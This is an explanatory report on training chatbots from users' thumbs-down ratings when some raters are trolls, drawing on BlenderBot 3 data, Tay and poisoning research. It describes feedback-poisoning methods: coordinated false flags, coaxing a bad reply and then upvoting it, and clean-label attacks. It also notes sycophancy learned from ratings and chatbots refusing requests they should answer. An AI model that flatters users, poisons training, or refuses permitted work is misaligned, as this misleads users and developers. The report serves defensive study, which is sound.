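# Learning from thumbs-down feedback on deployed chatbots when some users are trolls

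## What a thumbs-down is and how it can change a chatbot

Most public chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons beside each reply. Clicking the thumbs-down marks the reply as bad, and some products then ask for a reason. That mark, with or without a reason, is a *flag*. Developers can count flags to see how a product is doing, and they can train the next version of the chatbot on them to make similar replies rarer.

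Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users are called *organic feedback*, as opposed to the judgements of paid annotators. They are attractive because they come from the people the product is for. Shuster, Xu and colleagues argued in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that paid annotation is expensive, and that annotators write about whatever their instructions suggest, which may have little to do with what people want from a chatbot at home. They also conceded that ordinary users may not care enough to give useful feedback, and that some are hostile.

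BlenderBot 3 is a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022 for adults in the United States. The model is now old, but it still matters because Meta released it along with conversations and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users who had agreed to share them. This remains the fullest published record of its kind. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report that the release contains more than 353,000 conversations. They used part of it to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x.

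### From the click to the record

Suppose a user asks BlenderBot 3 for a good film about the sea and gets a reply about seafood. The user clicks thumbs-down and picks "off topic" from a menu of reasons that also includes "nonsensical or incorrect", "rude or inappropriate", "spam" and "other". In its next message, the bot gives a templated apology and may ask what it could have done better. The model itself has not changed yet, so the next person who asks about sea films may well get the same kind of reply.

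The click adds an entry to a log. To be useful for training, the entry needs at least the conversation up to that point, the reply, an identifier for the user, and the rating. The conversation matters because whether a reply is good depends on what came before it. The identifier lets a developer look at everything else that user has submitted. It also helps to know which version of the model wrote the reply, since developers often train a new model on complaints about an old one. Shuster and colleagues listed as an open question how well later models can learn from such data.

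### Which developers train on thumbs

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it teaches its models partly through "user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback". A few days later, it reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an update to GPT-4o had included an extra training signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled back that update within days of releasing it.

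Most of the other evidence consists of permissions. Under the terms in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumb in either direction allows the company to train on the entire conversation around it, even if the user has opted out of training. Business products are outside this arrangement by default. Anthropic has a similar rule for its chatbot Claude. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for training?* contains the equivalent rule for commercial customers. The French developer Mistral AI treats a thumb together with a comment as permission to use the rating, the input and the output, whatever plan the user is on, as it explains in Mistral AI's *Do you use my user data to train my artificial intelligence models?*

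Google refers to "feedback" in general. According to the August 2026 version of the questions and answers that accompany Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, users who switch off activity saving keep their future chats out of model training unless they send feedback, which can include the last 24 hours of chats as context. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, an undated announcement of a coming change, gives learning from "an aggregated set of thumbs up/thumbs down selections" as an example of what the company's Copilot models can do.

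OpenAI has trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and several competitors have reserved the right to. The phrase "may use" in their notices doesn't establish that they do, because lawyers draft such notices broadly. It is harder for outsiders to learn how many ratings are used in a training run and how much weight they get.

The privacy protections in these notices also make repeat trolls harder to catch. Anthropic detaches feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the account. Mistral AI strips the user's identity from rated exchanges and pools them into datasets, according to Mistral AI's *Can other people view my conversations?* To examine one person's record of flags, a developer would need some key that links them, such as a random code that doesn't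 name the person.

### From the record to a changed model

A chatbot writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole reply *y* to a conversation *x* is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. Real replies run to hundreds of tokens, so their probabilities are tiny. Training makes some replies more likely and others less likely, and the direction of that change is what matters.

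*Fine-tuning* means training a working model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Each batch slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities. Training on good replies makes the model more likely to produce them and similar ones. The developer can leave a flagged reply out of the data, so that the model learns nothing from it, or use it as a *negative training signal*, an update that lowers the reply's probability. Such an update makes the seafood answer rarer, but it doesn't supply a correct answer, such as the name of a film about the sea.

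Developers often keep a frozen copy of the chatbot as it was when training began, called the *reference model*, and measure drift from it. If the seafood reply had probability 0.02 under the reference model and has 0.005 after training, it is now a quarter as likely, which was the aim. Large shifts in the probability of replies that nobody complained about would be a reason to worry.

Flags can also change a chatbot indirectly, through a *reward model*, a second model that developers train to predict whether people would judge a reply good. In its account of ChatGPT updates, OpenAI says it first fine-tunes a base model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model write replies to prompts, rates them using reward signals from several sources, and updates the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. A reward model can supply one of those signals.

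It can also extend a small number of thumbs to many unrated replies. After training theirs on human marks, Xu and colleagues could use it to label every bot reply in the BlenderBot 3 logs, including the great majority that no user had marked. They expected this to smooth out some of the errors in the existing marks, but warned that it might introduce new ones.

### Few flags, mistaken flags, hostile flags

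BlenderBot 3's users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to fewer than one reply in twenty. A missing rating is hard to interpret, because the user may have thought the reply was fine or may have already closed the window.

Thumbs-downs also contain *label noise*, meaning errors in the marks a model learns from. A user may hit the wrong icon, misread the answer, or dislike an answer because it is true. A thumbs-down on a reply that was good by the developer's standard is a *false flag*, whatever the user's motive. This definition relies on the developer's standard, which users may reasonably dispute.

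Other users mean harm. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides users into helpers and trolls, and counts people who are only careless as trolls. To keep motive separate from accuracy, this report uses *helper* for someone who gives feedback in good faith and is sometimes wrong, and *troll* for someone whose feedback is deliberately wrong or meant to damage the model.

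Ju and colleagues modelled each kind of user with a small table of error probabilities. Their labels were "safe" and "unsafe", but the same idea applies to thumbs. Let *a* be the chance that a user marks a good reply as bad, and *b* the chance that the user marks a bad reply as good. A perfect helper has a = b = 0, someone who clicks at random has a = b = ½, and a troll who reverses every judgement has a = b = 1. Random marks carry no information, but the troll's marks carry as much as the perfect helper's if the developer knows which of those two users is the troll. In the main experiments, trolls reversed 80 percent of their labels, which is harder to spot than a perfect reversal and closer to how a person might behave.

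Random errors affect the overall result less as more people rate. If 200 helpers rate the same sort of good reply and each errs one time in ten, about 180 ratings will be right and 20 wrong. Trolls, however, can all push the same way. If 300 trolls also give that sort of reply a thumbs-down, the count becomes about 320 down and 180 up. Fewer trolls are needed on subjects with little feedback. Where helpers have left only five ratings, six trolls are a majority.

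Helpers' errors can also lean in one direction, and adding more helpers will not correct an error that most of them share. For example, OpenAI observed that user feedback sometimes favours the more agreeable reply.

### The case of Tay

Tay is the usual example in discussions of trolls and chatbots. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on March 23, 2016, as an experiment in conversation, with the slogan "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets." Microsoft took it offline less than 24 hours later, after it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets. One of them called the Holocaust "made up", according to Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016).

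*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) reviews Microsoft's response. In an emailed statement, the company blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On March 25, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote in a blog post called "Learning from Tay's introduction" that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot, but a subset of people had still exploited a vulnerability. Lee added that Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

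Lee also pointed to Xiaoice, a similar chatbot that Microsoft had released in China in 2014 and run without major trouble. Millions of young people there were exchanging messages with it every day, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*. That record turned out to be poor evidence of how users elsewhere would treat a chatbot.

How Tay learned is much less certain than the usual accounts suggest. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called it an experiment in "real-time machine learning", and the Future of Life Institute wrote that Tay incorporated the language of tweets sent to it. Both descriptions come from outside Microsoft, and Lee's post did not identify the vulnerability. Some of the offensive tweets required no learning, because users had found that Tay would echo text after the words "repeat after me".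 Others seem to have been Tay's own. A reporter for MIT Technology Review got an obscene reply on launch day without much provocation, which may reflect material that was in the system before any trolls arrived.

The attack, the tweets and the shutdown are well documented. The claim that trolls retrained Tay within hours is an inference. It may be right, and Microsoft's slogan makes it an easy one to draw.

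Tay wasn't a case of thumbs-down training either. The danger came from what users wrote, because a system that imitates its users lets a troll supply the words. A thumb gives a troll less control, since it can only raise or lower the odds of replies that the chatbot itself produced. But a user can regain some of that control by coaxing out a bad reply and then approving it.

Some of what Miller and colleagues wrote about Tay still applies to thumbs ratings. Tay couldn't judge the credibility of the people manipulating it, and Miller and colleagues suggested that it might have avoided the worst outcomes if its designers had given it a way to do so. They also noted that Tay's tweets went straight to the public. If Microsoft's staff had reviewed them first, the attackers would never have known whether they had succeeded.

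### Why training happens in batches

Miller and colleagues distinguished ordinary software, which engineers freeze at release, from *learning software*, which keeps changing while people use it. Users of ordinary software get the program that engineers tested, but nobody has tested the version of learning software that will be running an hour from now.

Batch training is safer than updating a deployed chatbot online. The developer collects conversations and flags for weeks or months without changing the deployed model, then trains a new version on the accumulated data to replace it. Shuster and colleagues advertised BlenderBot 3 as a system that "continually" learns, but a footnote explained that training would run in successive large batches and that "the model is not updated online". OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly the first year after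 its launch, so a rating given to ChatGPT in that period could easily have taken weeks to have any effect.

The wait gives a developer time to compare users with one another, have vetted annotators recheck a sample of flags, remove suspicious accounts, and test the new version against the old one. It also takes away the quick reward that Tay's attackers enjoyed, since a troll who flags good replies sees no result that day and may never be able to tell whether the flags had any effect. But corrections also reach users late, and a bad batch that gets through the checks reaches all of them at once.

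Before training BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues froze the data that BlenderBot 3 had gathered between August 5 and November 17, 2022. They paid crowdworkers for new ratings of thousands of the messages, and they tried discarding feedback from users whose ratings disagreed too often with a model's predictions.

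## Collecting flags and measuring how often they are right

Crowdworkers re-rated the BlenderBot 3 replies that users had marked with a thumbs-down and judged about half of them good. Some of those flags were slips, some were matters of taste and some may have been malicious, but a developer can't tell which from the click alone. How much a developer can learn about a flag later depends on what the interface asked for and what the system recorded at the time.

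### What to ask the user for

Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes a second and gives the developer one of two values. A menu of reasons, such as the one in BlenderBot 3, takes another click and records what kind of fault the user saw. A free-text box lets the user describe the fault, and a correction box lets them write the reply the chatbot should have given. More detailed feedback gives the developer more to train on but requires more unpaid work from users.

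Many people don't give feedback when a chatbot replies badly. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 people who regularly use chatbots for complex tasks and 5 who don't. After a bad reply, they mostly rephrased the request, started a new conversation, tried another chatbot or did the job themselves. Some found it hard to explain what was wrong even when they could see it, and several of the inexperienced users hadn't known they could give feedback. Better design helps somewhat. In a second study, 20 people used both ChatGPT's ordinary interface and one built to draw out feedback, and they gave more and better feedback with the second.

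Shuster and colleagues tested which kind of feedback is most useful. Crowdworkers chose from about 1,000 tasks and worked through them in conversation with chatbots that could search the internet. On each turn the workers gave several kinds of feedback, from a good-or-bad mark to a corrected reply. These chatbots can go wrong when writing the search query, using the results or wording the reply, so the workers could also identify the faulty step, or *module*, and suggest a better output for it. Meta then trained versions of two older three-billion-parameter chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on the different kinds of feedback.

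| Feedback used in training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free text | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good-or-bad marks | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Feedback on the faulty module | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Module feedback and marks together | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Module feedback was the best single kind for both chatbots, and adding marks to it helped further. Corrected replies did better than simple marks for BlenderBot 2 but worse for SeeKeR. The results for marks also depend on the training method. The figures in the table come from DIRECTOR, which steers the model away from disliked wording as it writes. Having the chatbot write several replies and pick the one with the best predicted mark gave 36.1 and 53.7 percent.

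Training on marks raised the share of good replies but not the score that workers gave the chatbot at the end of a conversation. BlenderBot 2 scored 3.09 before training on marks and 3.07 after, while training on corrected replies raised its score to 3.37.

Meta paid people to fill in every feedback box in the experiment, so the results don't show which box a developer should put on a public website. If 50 users click a thumb for every one who writes a correction, the thumbs may be more useful in total. A sensible compromise is to ask for the thumb first and make the rest optional, as BlenderBot 3 did.

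### What to log, and what it costs in privacy

Filtering out bad feedback later requires more than a basic log entry of conversation, reply, rating, user identifier and model version. To judge whether someone's flags are reliable, a developer needs all of that person's ratings, including thumbs-ups, since a user who likes every insult and dislikes every polite answer reveals bad faith through both kinds of rating. Timestamps reveal bursts, such as 40 accounts flagging the same subject within an hour. The log should also include the reason chosen from the menu and any free text.

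The system also needs to record the replies that nobody rated, or at least count them by user and topic. Otherwise, 20 flags could have come from 30 replies or from 30,000.

It is easy to forget to record whether the model wrote the flagged reply. When BlenderBot 3's safety system judged a message potentially unsafe, the bot changed the subject. A user who then clicked "off topic" was correct, but the developers had chosen that behaviour, so training shouldn't penalise the model for it.

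The privacy risk comes mostly from linking these records. The conversation around a flag may contain a name or a diagnosis, and a key that links one person's flags also links those conversations. Someone who reads several of them could work out who the user is, even if the key is a random code. Meta told BlenderBot 3's users not to type in personal information. A checkbox let them withhold a conversation from the research data, and Meta removed identifying details before crowdworkers saw the text. A developer can reduce the remaining risk by storing the linking key apart from the conversations and deleting it once the filtering is done.

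### How few replies get a mark

In the BlenderBot 3 data that Xu and colleagues analysed, 31 percent of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 19 percent of conversations contained one. Users liked about 2.3 percent of the bot's replies and disliked about 2.2 percent. Most of the dislikes were for replies that were nonsensical (1.04 percent of all replies) or off-topic (0.85 percent). Users marked 0.1 percent of replies as inappropriate, but crowdworkers who read a sample put the share at 1.1 percent, about ten times as high.

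Written complaints are not much more common. Sharma and colleagues cite WildFeedback, a dataset drawn from 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, only 38,992 of which contained feedback. Some of that feedback was no more specific than "wrong".

Users often give no sign that a reply has failed, so unmarked replies can't be assumed to be good. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations that people had held with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. About 63 percent contained some kind of failure. In 79 percent of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, and in just 12 percent the user's messages clearly showed the failure. Often the user left. In other cases, the chatbot gave a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant, or it confidently stated something false, and the user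 believed it and might well have clicked thumbs-up.

These figures cover what people typed, which is only a rough guide to what they would have clicked. They also depend on the length of the conversation. About 63 percent of the conversations were a single request and reply, so the user never wrote a second message in which to complain. Even in longer conversations, users did not mention 50 percent of the failures.

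Potts and Sudhof also had newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer about 2,000 of the old requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop in failures is informative, but the finding about visibility is much less so, because no users saw the new replies, so none could object to them.

A lack of complaints also means different things from different users. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6 percent of failures were invisible among the users least skilled at working with chatbots, against 22.1 percent among highly skilled users, who push back and refine their requests more. The topic also matters. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where many users are experts and can check whether the code works. A chatbot developer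 who learns only from complaints will therefore hear mostly from experienced people about faults that are easy to verify.

### Correcting for who bothers to click

If annoyed users click more readily than satisfied ones, the share of thumbs that point up will make a chatbot look worse than it is. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, propose a correction. Let *q* be the share of replies that are good, *r* the chance that a user rates a good reply, and *κ* (kappa) the number of times likelier a user is to rate a bad one. If every rating is honest, then:

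thumbs-ups per reply = q × r

thumbs-downs per reply = (1 − q) × κ × r

In the worked example, a developer's dashboard shows a thumbs-up on 5 percent of replies and a thumbs-down on 10 percent, so only a third of the ratings are positive. Dividing the second equation by the first gives 2 = κ(1 − q)/q, so q = κ/(κ + 2).

If satisfied and dissatisfied users click equally often, κ is 1 and a third of the replies are good. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely to click, half the replies are good, and if they are four times as likely, two thirds are. We can't tell which is true from the dashboard, because its data give only two equations for three unknowns, and collecting more ratings of the same kind won't change that.

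Morandi and Viswanathan deal with this by supplying plausible ranges for r and κ in advance. To find the middle of each range, they suggest assuming that about half of all replies are good, which makes r 10 percent and κ 2 in the example. Their program then sorts conversations into topics by similarity of meaning and estimates q for each topic, updating r and κ from their starting values based on the data. Finally, it averages the topic estimates, weighting each by its number of conversations. This matters because users may rate coding answers ten times as often as recipes, and a plain average of the ratings would then mostly describe coding.

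They tested the method on a public collection of chatbot replies that GPT-4 had scored for quality. By those scores, 62.5 percent of the replies were good. They hid the scores and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to rate a reply if it was bad. Only 26.2 percent of the simulated ratings were thumbs-ups. Reweighting by topic raised the estimate to 36.4 percent, and adding the assumed ranges for r and κ raised it to 54.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 37.6 to 72.0. When the simulated users had no bias towards rating bad replies, the correction made the estimate worse, missing the true figure by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the raw share of thumbs-ups.

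The result depends heavily on the starting assumption. If κ is chosen on the premise that half the replies are good, the formula will return one half, however good the chatbot is. Morandi and Viswanathan answer that their ranges are wide enough to allow for a poor guess. That held in their test, where the true figure was fairly close to half.

BlenderBot 3 would have been a harder case. Slightly fewer than half of its ratings were thumbs-up, so the shortcut would set κ at about 1.1 and q at 50 percent, while crowdworkers judged 83 percent of its replies good. Morandi and Viswanathan also assume honest feedback and leave coordinated manipulation to future work.

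A developer who can afford annotators should have them rate a random sample of replies, which measures q directly. About 400 replies are enough to estimate q to within five percentage points. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend using a small labelled set like this to check their own estimate.

### How often a flag is right

Measuring the accuracy of flags requires comparing them with *trusted labels*, a small set of judgements from vetted annotators. Xu and colleagues put crowdworkers through an onboarding task, then had three of them judge each reply in separate samples of liked, unmarked and flagged replies, and used the majority judgement. The table gives the share of replies in each sample that the crowdworkers called good.

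| User's mark | Number of replies | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked | 51,338 | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Other | 5,195 | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |

These counts come from Xu and colleagues' table comparing users' marks with crowdworkers' verdicts. They differ somewhat from the totals in the deployment statistics table.

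To get one figure for all flags, each row has to count in proportion to its size. The crowdworkers judged every reply marked inappropriate but only about 7 percent of those marked off topic, so simply pooling their verdicts would give the rare category too much influence. Weighting by the number of replies gives:

(0.384 × 21,584 + 0.458 × 2,272 + 0.532 × 26,747 + 0.705 × 5,195) / 55,798 ≈ 0.49

About 51 percent of flagged replies were bad, compared with about 17 percent of all the bot's replies. A flag therefore triples the chance that a reply is bad, which makes it useful evidence. But if a developer trained the model against every flagged reply, about 49 percent of those replies would be good. A thumbs-up adds less information, raising the chance that a reply is good from about 83 percent to about 90 percent.

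Users also failed to flag most of the bad replies. The rows add up to nearly 500,000 bad replies, and users flagged about 6 percent of them. They flagged about 1.2 percent of the good replies, so they were nearly five times as likely to flag a bad reply as a good one. Half of the flags were still false, because good replies outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one.

As a chatbot improves, a larger share of its flags will be false if users keep flagging good and bad replies at the same rates. Suppose 95 percent of replies are good, and users flag 6 percent of the bad ones and 1.2 percent of the good ones. About four in five flags will then be false, even though users are no more careless or hostile than before. Meta's follow-up fits this pattern. Crowdworkers judged 14.7 percent of BlenderBot 3's replies bad, against 5.6 percent for its successor, BlenderBot 3x. The share of replies that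 users disliked fell much less, from 1.63 to 1.40 percent. That comparison covered only 957 conversations, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the arithmetic holds for any product in which users sometimes flag good replies, so an accuracy figure measured on one model shouldn't be applied to the next.

Asking users to pick a reason from a menu is worth the extra click because flags with some reasons are right more often than others. Crowdworkers agreed that a reply was bad for 62 percent of "off topic" flags but only 30 percent of "other" flags. Without the reasons, a developer would have had to treat both kinds of flag alike.

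The reasons users give are still only a rough guide to what was wrong with a reply. In an early trial of the smallest BlenderBot 3, users split their complaints almost evenly between off-topic and nonsensical replies. Crowdworkers who sorted the bad replies from that trial labeled 73 percent off topic and 27 percent nonsensical.

That trial also shows how much the result depends on the rule for combining annotators. Shuster and colleagues counted a reply as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it, and found that crowdworkers agreed with 79 percent of users' dislikes. Xu and colleagues later required a majority and found 51 percent agreement.

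A published accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to combine workers' judgments. Suppose each of three workers independently has a 40 percent chance of disliking a flagged reply. The chance that at least one dislikes it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent, while the chance that at least two do is 35 percent. The real gap between the two studies is smaller, partly because some replies are bad enough for everyone to notice. The studies also covered different models and periods. Agreement on likes moved the other way, as expected, from 70 percent under the strict rule to 90 percent under majority vote.

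The mix of users can also change. Before the public launch, Meta attracted a few people through advertisements and saw few hostile conversations. After press coverage and social media posts, many more users wanted to talk about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive. A developer who measures flag accuracy in a trial before launch should measure it again afterward.

### Hostile conversations, mostly sincere flags

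The last two columns of the table separate standard from adversarial conversations. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if Meta's automatic safety classifier marked more than 5 percent of its messages as unsafe. They did not use the users' own flags to make this division. About 60,000 of the 227,000 conversations were adversarial. Crowdworkers found 23 percent of the users' messages in these conversations inappropriate, compared with 5 percent in standard conversations.

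Flags were right slightly more often in adversarial conversations, where about 55 percent of flagged replies were bad, than in standard ones, where 50 percent were. These figures combine the verdicts with how often each group used each reason.

Part of the explanation is that the bot did worse when people provoked it, so there was more to complain about. It is therefore fairer to compare flagged replies with unmarked ones in the same group. In standard conversations, the odds that a reply was bad were almost six times as high for flagged replies as for unmarked ones, and in adversarial conversations they were four times as high. Flags from adversarial conversations were thus somewhat less informative, but still quite useful. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback in these conversations was probably genuine.

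Thumbs-ups were less reliable. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers called 80.9 percent of liked replies good, only slightly more than the 76.6 percent for unmarked ones. This could happen if some users were goading the bot into saying something foul and then liking the reply, though the numbers would be the same if they were amused rather than malicious. Users also marked a smaller share of replies in these conversations, liking 1.5 percent and disliking about 1.6 percent, compared with 2.6 and 2.4 percent in standard conversations.

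These averages don't rule out a small group of determined trolls. Swearing at a chatbot is a poor test of whether someone lies about its replies, and a person who wanted to damage the model could stay polite and never trigger the safety classifier. A few hundred deliberate false flags would be hard to notice in a total of 55,798, even if they all concerned one subject, where they could do real damage.

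### Why users flag good replies

Honest mistakes are probably the most familiar cause. They matter less as ratings accumulate, unless many users share the same misconception.

Differences in taste are harder to call errors. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan. The complaint is sincere and useful for helping that user, but a model trained on it might start giving everyone vegan recipes. They collected negative comments from real conversations and used Gemini 3 Flash to identify those that should apply to anyone who asked the same question, which came to 47.9 percent. A human annotator who reviewed 165 of these classifications agreed with 86 percent of them. If thumbs-downs are at all similar, a large share of the sincere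 ones reflect what one person wanted in one conversation.

A user may understand a correct refusal perfectly and still give it a thumbs-down. For example, someone who asks how to break into a neighbour's wifi may be annoyed by a polite no. If the developer trains the chatbot to avoid flagged replies, it will become less likely to refuse such requests and may start to help with them. This can happen even if the users don't coordinate or mean any harm to the model. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, treated refusals and badly written requests as possible causes of negative feedback that they had to separate from poor replies. A developer can do the same by tagging refusals in the log and having annotators check them against the company's policy. Some flags on refusals will be right, since chatbots also refuse requests they should have answered.

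A deliberate false flag on a correct answer about vaccines looks the same in the log as a flag from someone who sincerely believes the answer is wrong. Annotators who read the whole conversation can judge whether the reply was good, whether it was a proper refusal, and whether the complaint would apply to other people, but they can rarely determine motive from one click. Evidence of trolling comes from patterns, such as one account whose flags are wrong far more often than chance would explain, or many accounts that make the same unusual error in the same week.

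The causes of false flags also call for different responses. The developer can collect more ratings to outvote scattered mistakes, use flags that reflect taste only to personalise that user's replies, and check flagged refusals against policy. Treating every false flag as an attack would exclude many ordinary users along with the trolls.

### Faults that users notice and models miss

When feedback is this sparse and noisy, a developer might prefer to have a strong language model find the bad replies instead of users. Liu and colleagues offered some support for this. They had a model rewrite replies with and without the user's comment, and the rewrites made without it scored higher on a reward model.

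Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the judging was at fault. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly in coding, mathematics and logic, along with answers from OpenAI's o3 model, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in the answers. In one case, it removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive users, so that the command would delete all users. Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the damaged answers, both with and without a comment explaining how to fix the error. The comment raised the share of answers repaired from 86.3 to 95.6 percent for Gemini and from 42.7 to 77.9 percent for Qwen. With 1,000 comments from real conversations, the rates rose from 70 to 89 percent for Gemini and from 26 to 53 percent for Qwen.

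The test closest to a thumbs-down used a comment that said only that the answer was wrong. On a sample of 400 damaged answers, this comment raised Gemini's repair rate from 86.3 to 89.7 percent and Qwen's from 49.2 to 59.5 percent. It helped because it indicated that there was a fault to look for. A full explanation helped about three times as much.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then picked out the cases in which only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem. They had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge whether that revision or the one made without feedback was better. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge chose the repaired answer in 54.6 percent of the planted-error cases and 34 percent of the real ones. Otherwise it called a tie or chose the answer that was still wrong. The researchers found signs that it favoured changes of style over changes of substance. It did much better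 on Qwen's revisions of the planted errors, where it chose the repaired answer 80.9 percent of the time. When Gemini 3 Flash judged revisions from that same set, it was right 87.7 percent of the time on errors it could repair unaided and 72.2 percent on errors it could repair only with the comment. This suggests that a model judges less accurately when it could not have fixed the error unaided.

The study's title overstates the result, since the judge did recognise many of the repairs. The results from real conversations are also less reliable than those from planted errors. A language model judged whether each revision had fixed the user's complaint, and on real conversations it agreed with human annotators only weakly (a score of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). The models revised their answers on the spot. Don-Yehiya and colleagues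 expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they did not train a model to test this.

The result matters for measuring flag accuracy because a language model is the cheapest source of trusted labels. If the model misses the same faults as the chatbot, it will label a faulty reply as good and record the user's correct flag as false. The error will be largest for the most useful flags, which are those on faults the chatbot can't find by itself.

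Human annotators have limits too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave up on having people compare the pairs of revised answers because the answers were long and covered too many specialist subjects. Before deciding that a user was wrong to flag a technical answer, a developer may need to consult an expert or test the answer directly, for example by running the code.

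## Deciding which kinds of attack to expect

To find trolls by their behavior, a developer has to decide which patterns to look for. Someone who clicks thumbs-down on every reply stands out after a few dozen clicks, but fifty people who each flag one accurate answer about the same politician may have otherwise spotless records. A *threat model* describes the attackers a system should withstand, including what they want, what they can do, how many accounts they have and whether they work together.

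### What attackers want and what they control

Vandals want the chatbot to get worse and don't much care how. Other attackers want to suppress true answers, for example about a massacre that a government denies. Still others want to plant something, such as a false claim or a careless coding habit. *Feedback poisoning* means submitting feedback to plant a chosen behaviour in the next version of the model.

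Some of these aims require more care than others. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to measure an attack, including efficiency (how much data the attacker has to corrupt), stealth, and persistence (whether the effect survives further training). A vandal has little use for stealth, since an attack that the developer notices still does damage if the developer throws away a month of feedback. Someone planting a claim needs the chatbot to work normally on everything else, or the developer will investigate before releasing it.

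Much of the research on poisoning assumes an attacker who can write training examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who chooses the prompt and the rating, while the chatbot writes the reply. Such an attacker can still prompt the chatbot into giving a bad reply and then give it a thumbs-up. If users also have a correction box, the attacker can write the reply directly.

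Attackers can also use accurate feedback. Fendley and colleagues define a *clean-label* attack as one in which a human checker would accept the label on every poisoned example. For example, a group could flag real mistakes only in answers about one party's candidates. Annotators would confirm every flag, but training might still make the chatbot more careful about one party than the other.

### The troll types in SafetyMix

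Ju and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyMix to compare ways of filtering out trolls. Its simulated users supply messages and label them "safe" or "unsafe". The messages come from a pool of 30,000 written by crowdworkers. Half are ordinary and half are deliberately hard to classify, such as an insult that contains no rude words. The table lists each type of user. As before, *a* is the chance that a user marks something good as bad, and *b* is the chance that a user marks something bad as good.

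| User | Messages | Labels | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| Troll | Ordinary | 80% reversed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Master troll | Hard cases | 80% reversed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | 80% random | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and hard | Always "safe" | 0 | 1 |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and hard | Always "unsafe" | 1 | 0 |
| Gaslight troll | Hard and unsafe only | Always "safe" | – | 1 |

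The figures for the lazy troll are based on the assumption that a random label has an even chance of being right.

When a + b = 1, a user flags good and bad replies equally often, so their marks carry no information. This is true of both the safe troll and the unsafe troll, though they can still distort the totals. The lazy troll's marks remain slightly useful.

With thumbs ratings, an unsafe troll gives every reply a thumbs-down, and a safe troll gives every reply a thumbs-up. A gaslight troll coaxes the chatbot into bad replies and gives those a thumbs-up. Training only on thumbs-downs protects a developer from safe and gaslight trolls, who never give them. This is a real advantage because most of the benchmark's filters did worst against gaslight trolls, but the developer loses the thumbs-ups, which made up about half of BlenderBot 3's ratings.

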